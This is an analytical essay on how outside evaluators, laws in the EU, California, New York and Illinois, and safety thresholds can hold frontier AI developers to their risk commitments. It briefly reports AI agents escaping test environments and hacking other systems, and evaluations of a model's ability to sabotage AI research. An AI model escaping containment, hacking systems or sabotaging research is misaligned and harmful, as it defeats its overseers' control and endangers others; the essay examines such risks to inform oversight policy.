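Mistral and Cohere appear to have no public agreement to embed evaluators. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access to models. Meta is not an example of a developer with doubtful leaders accepting outside evaluators, because its leaders did not share LeCun's doubts and he had left before the 2026 pilot began.

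This doesn't show that the doubters refused, because METR may never have asked them. An evaluator with few staff will sensibly start with the strongest models. Outsiders do test Mistral's and Cohere's systems before major releases, but they have no public role in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Almost all the evidence on outside review comes from companies whose leaders say they take the danger seriously. Anthropic, for example, answered METR's questions, shared a franker version of its report and let METR publish an awkward conclusion. A chief executive who thinks the questions are silly could answer them slowly and give the reviewers an old model. Nobody knows how well the current voluntary arrangements would work under such a leader.

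Leaders who expect no dangerous capabilities can benefit from accepting outside testers even if they are right. Customers and regulators will discount a low-risk finding from a company that has called the risk science fiction, but they would have more reason to believe it from a tester who expected to find dangerous capabilities.

### Enforcing the promise

Without a law or a contract, a developer that ignores its own trigger mainly risks criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing, though he would prefer companies to honour thresholds even then. A developer whose leaders expect no dangerous capabilities will think every crossing is harmless.

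The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Losing access to the European market is probably a greater threat to a reluctant company than a fine. In the earlier example, an unprepared developer would lose €60 million by delaying a model for a year. A €15 million fine would cost it much less, and a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €60 million only if the company had more than €2 billion in sales. But a company that loses access to the European market gains nothing there by releasing early.

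The Commission may use these powers soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. Neither company's leaders doubt that dangerous capabilities will emerge, so the investigations would not show how the Commission treats a developer that reports none.

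In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of Senate Bill 53, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. That penalty is small compared with the cost of a year's delay, but a lawsuit also brings publicity and forces the company to produce documents. The law also protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. If sceptical leaders dismiss a result, those reports may be the only way the attorney general learns of it.

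New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state office will oversee these developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has gone further on outside checks. MINT Research reports that from January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

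### A law that enforces an empty promise

Enforcement can leave a poorly chosen trigger in place. Suppose a framework's only biological threshold is a model that can design, make and release a pandemic virus without any human help. The company publishes the framework, tests every model against it and reports honestly that none has come close. An auditor confirms that the company has kept every promise. But its latest model guides amateurs through most of the work, and the company applies no safeguards because it never promised any for that case.

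Enforcement can even widen this gap. When a broken promise brings a fine, a company's lawyers have a reason to recommend fewer and vaguer promises. A company that sincerely expects no dangerous capabilities will see no harm to the public in following that advice. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could not have arisen if its framework had contained no rule about misalignment safeguards.

Under California's law, developers must describe their thresholds but may choose them, so they can set them too high. The EU's AI Act leaves less room for this. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk whatever their own documents promise, so the Commission could object that a threshold is too high to meet that duty. The Commission would still have to decide where the threshold should be, and no court has tested such an objection.

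Lawmakers could close most of the gap by setting a minimum threshold for a few dangers and letting companies adopt stricter ones. If lawmakers don't feel able to set a minimum, they could give a public body the power to reject a company's threshold and require it to propose another. A company could keep its own wording if it showed that its threshold would trigger the safeguards at least as early. Leaders who doubt the danger could then use a better test if they had one, but they couldn't justify a weaker threshold just by predicting that dangerous capabilities won't appear.

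### Why outside control can fail or cost too much

Hiring several outside reviewers helps less than it seems if they share blind spots. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of dangerous models. If their mistakes were independent, only 9% of dangerous models would get past both. But if 20% have abilities that neither reviewer would think to look for, and their other mistakes are independent, about 21% will get past both. A second reviewer with different training is therefore better than one from the same circle, and the developer should not choose both reviewers.

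Even good evaluators run out of tests that are hard enough. When Apollo Research examined Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model exceeded the human baselines and nearly reached the maximum score on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. This left Apollo less confident that it knew the limits of the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can assess models rigorously and securely. Its members have an interest in keeping outsiders' powers modest, but the shortage is hard to dispute because the same evaluators work with company after company.

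In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether it is too early to talk about auditing. An auditor normally compares a company's claims with a settled standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence made public because shared standards cannot develop from private judgements. This is a good argument against treating an audit certificate as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument against outside tests of hacking, where the model either breaks into the target or does not. A developer could start with those tests.

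Outsiders may also be too cautious. A reviewer who clears a model that later causes a disaster will lose their reputation, while one who delays a harmless model will probably get complaints only from the company. A developer that doubts its models will be dangerous can fairly ask for protection, such as a deadline for the reviewer's decision and a quick appeal to a second body. The safeguards should stay on during the appeal, or the company could appeal every time and release the model before the second body ruled.

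Mensch's argument that regulation helps OpenAI and Anthropic shut out competitors has some support from banking. Only the largest German banks could afford the approved risk models, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the smaller banks. But they gained this advantage because they were allowed to assess themselves. The small banks stayed under a cruder rule with fixed charges, which gave them less to manipulate and cost less to follow. For AI, a standard outside test could likewise be easier for a small company than having to produce a long risk report that takes a team to write.

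External evaluations need not have a large direct cost. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and The Future Society, in an older estimate, put the cost of external evaluations at well under 1% of a model's development cost. Staff time and a delayed launch would probably cost more than the evaluations themselves. Governments could pay for the first test of a small company's model, since the public gets much of the benefit.

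Lawmakers in California and Illinois have instead protected small companies with revenue limits. These limits are simple to administer, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company can publish a very capable open model while it still earns little, and a company that considers itself too small to matter is among the most likely to skip the tests. A cheap screening test, run by someone outside the company, would be a fairer way to decide which small developers need the full evaluation.
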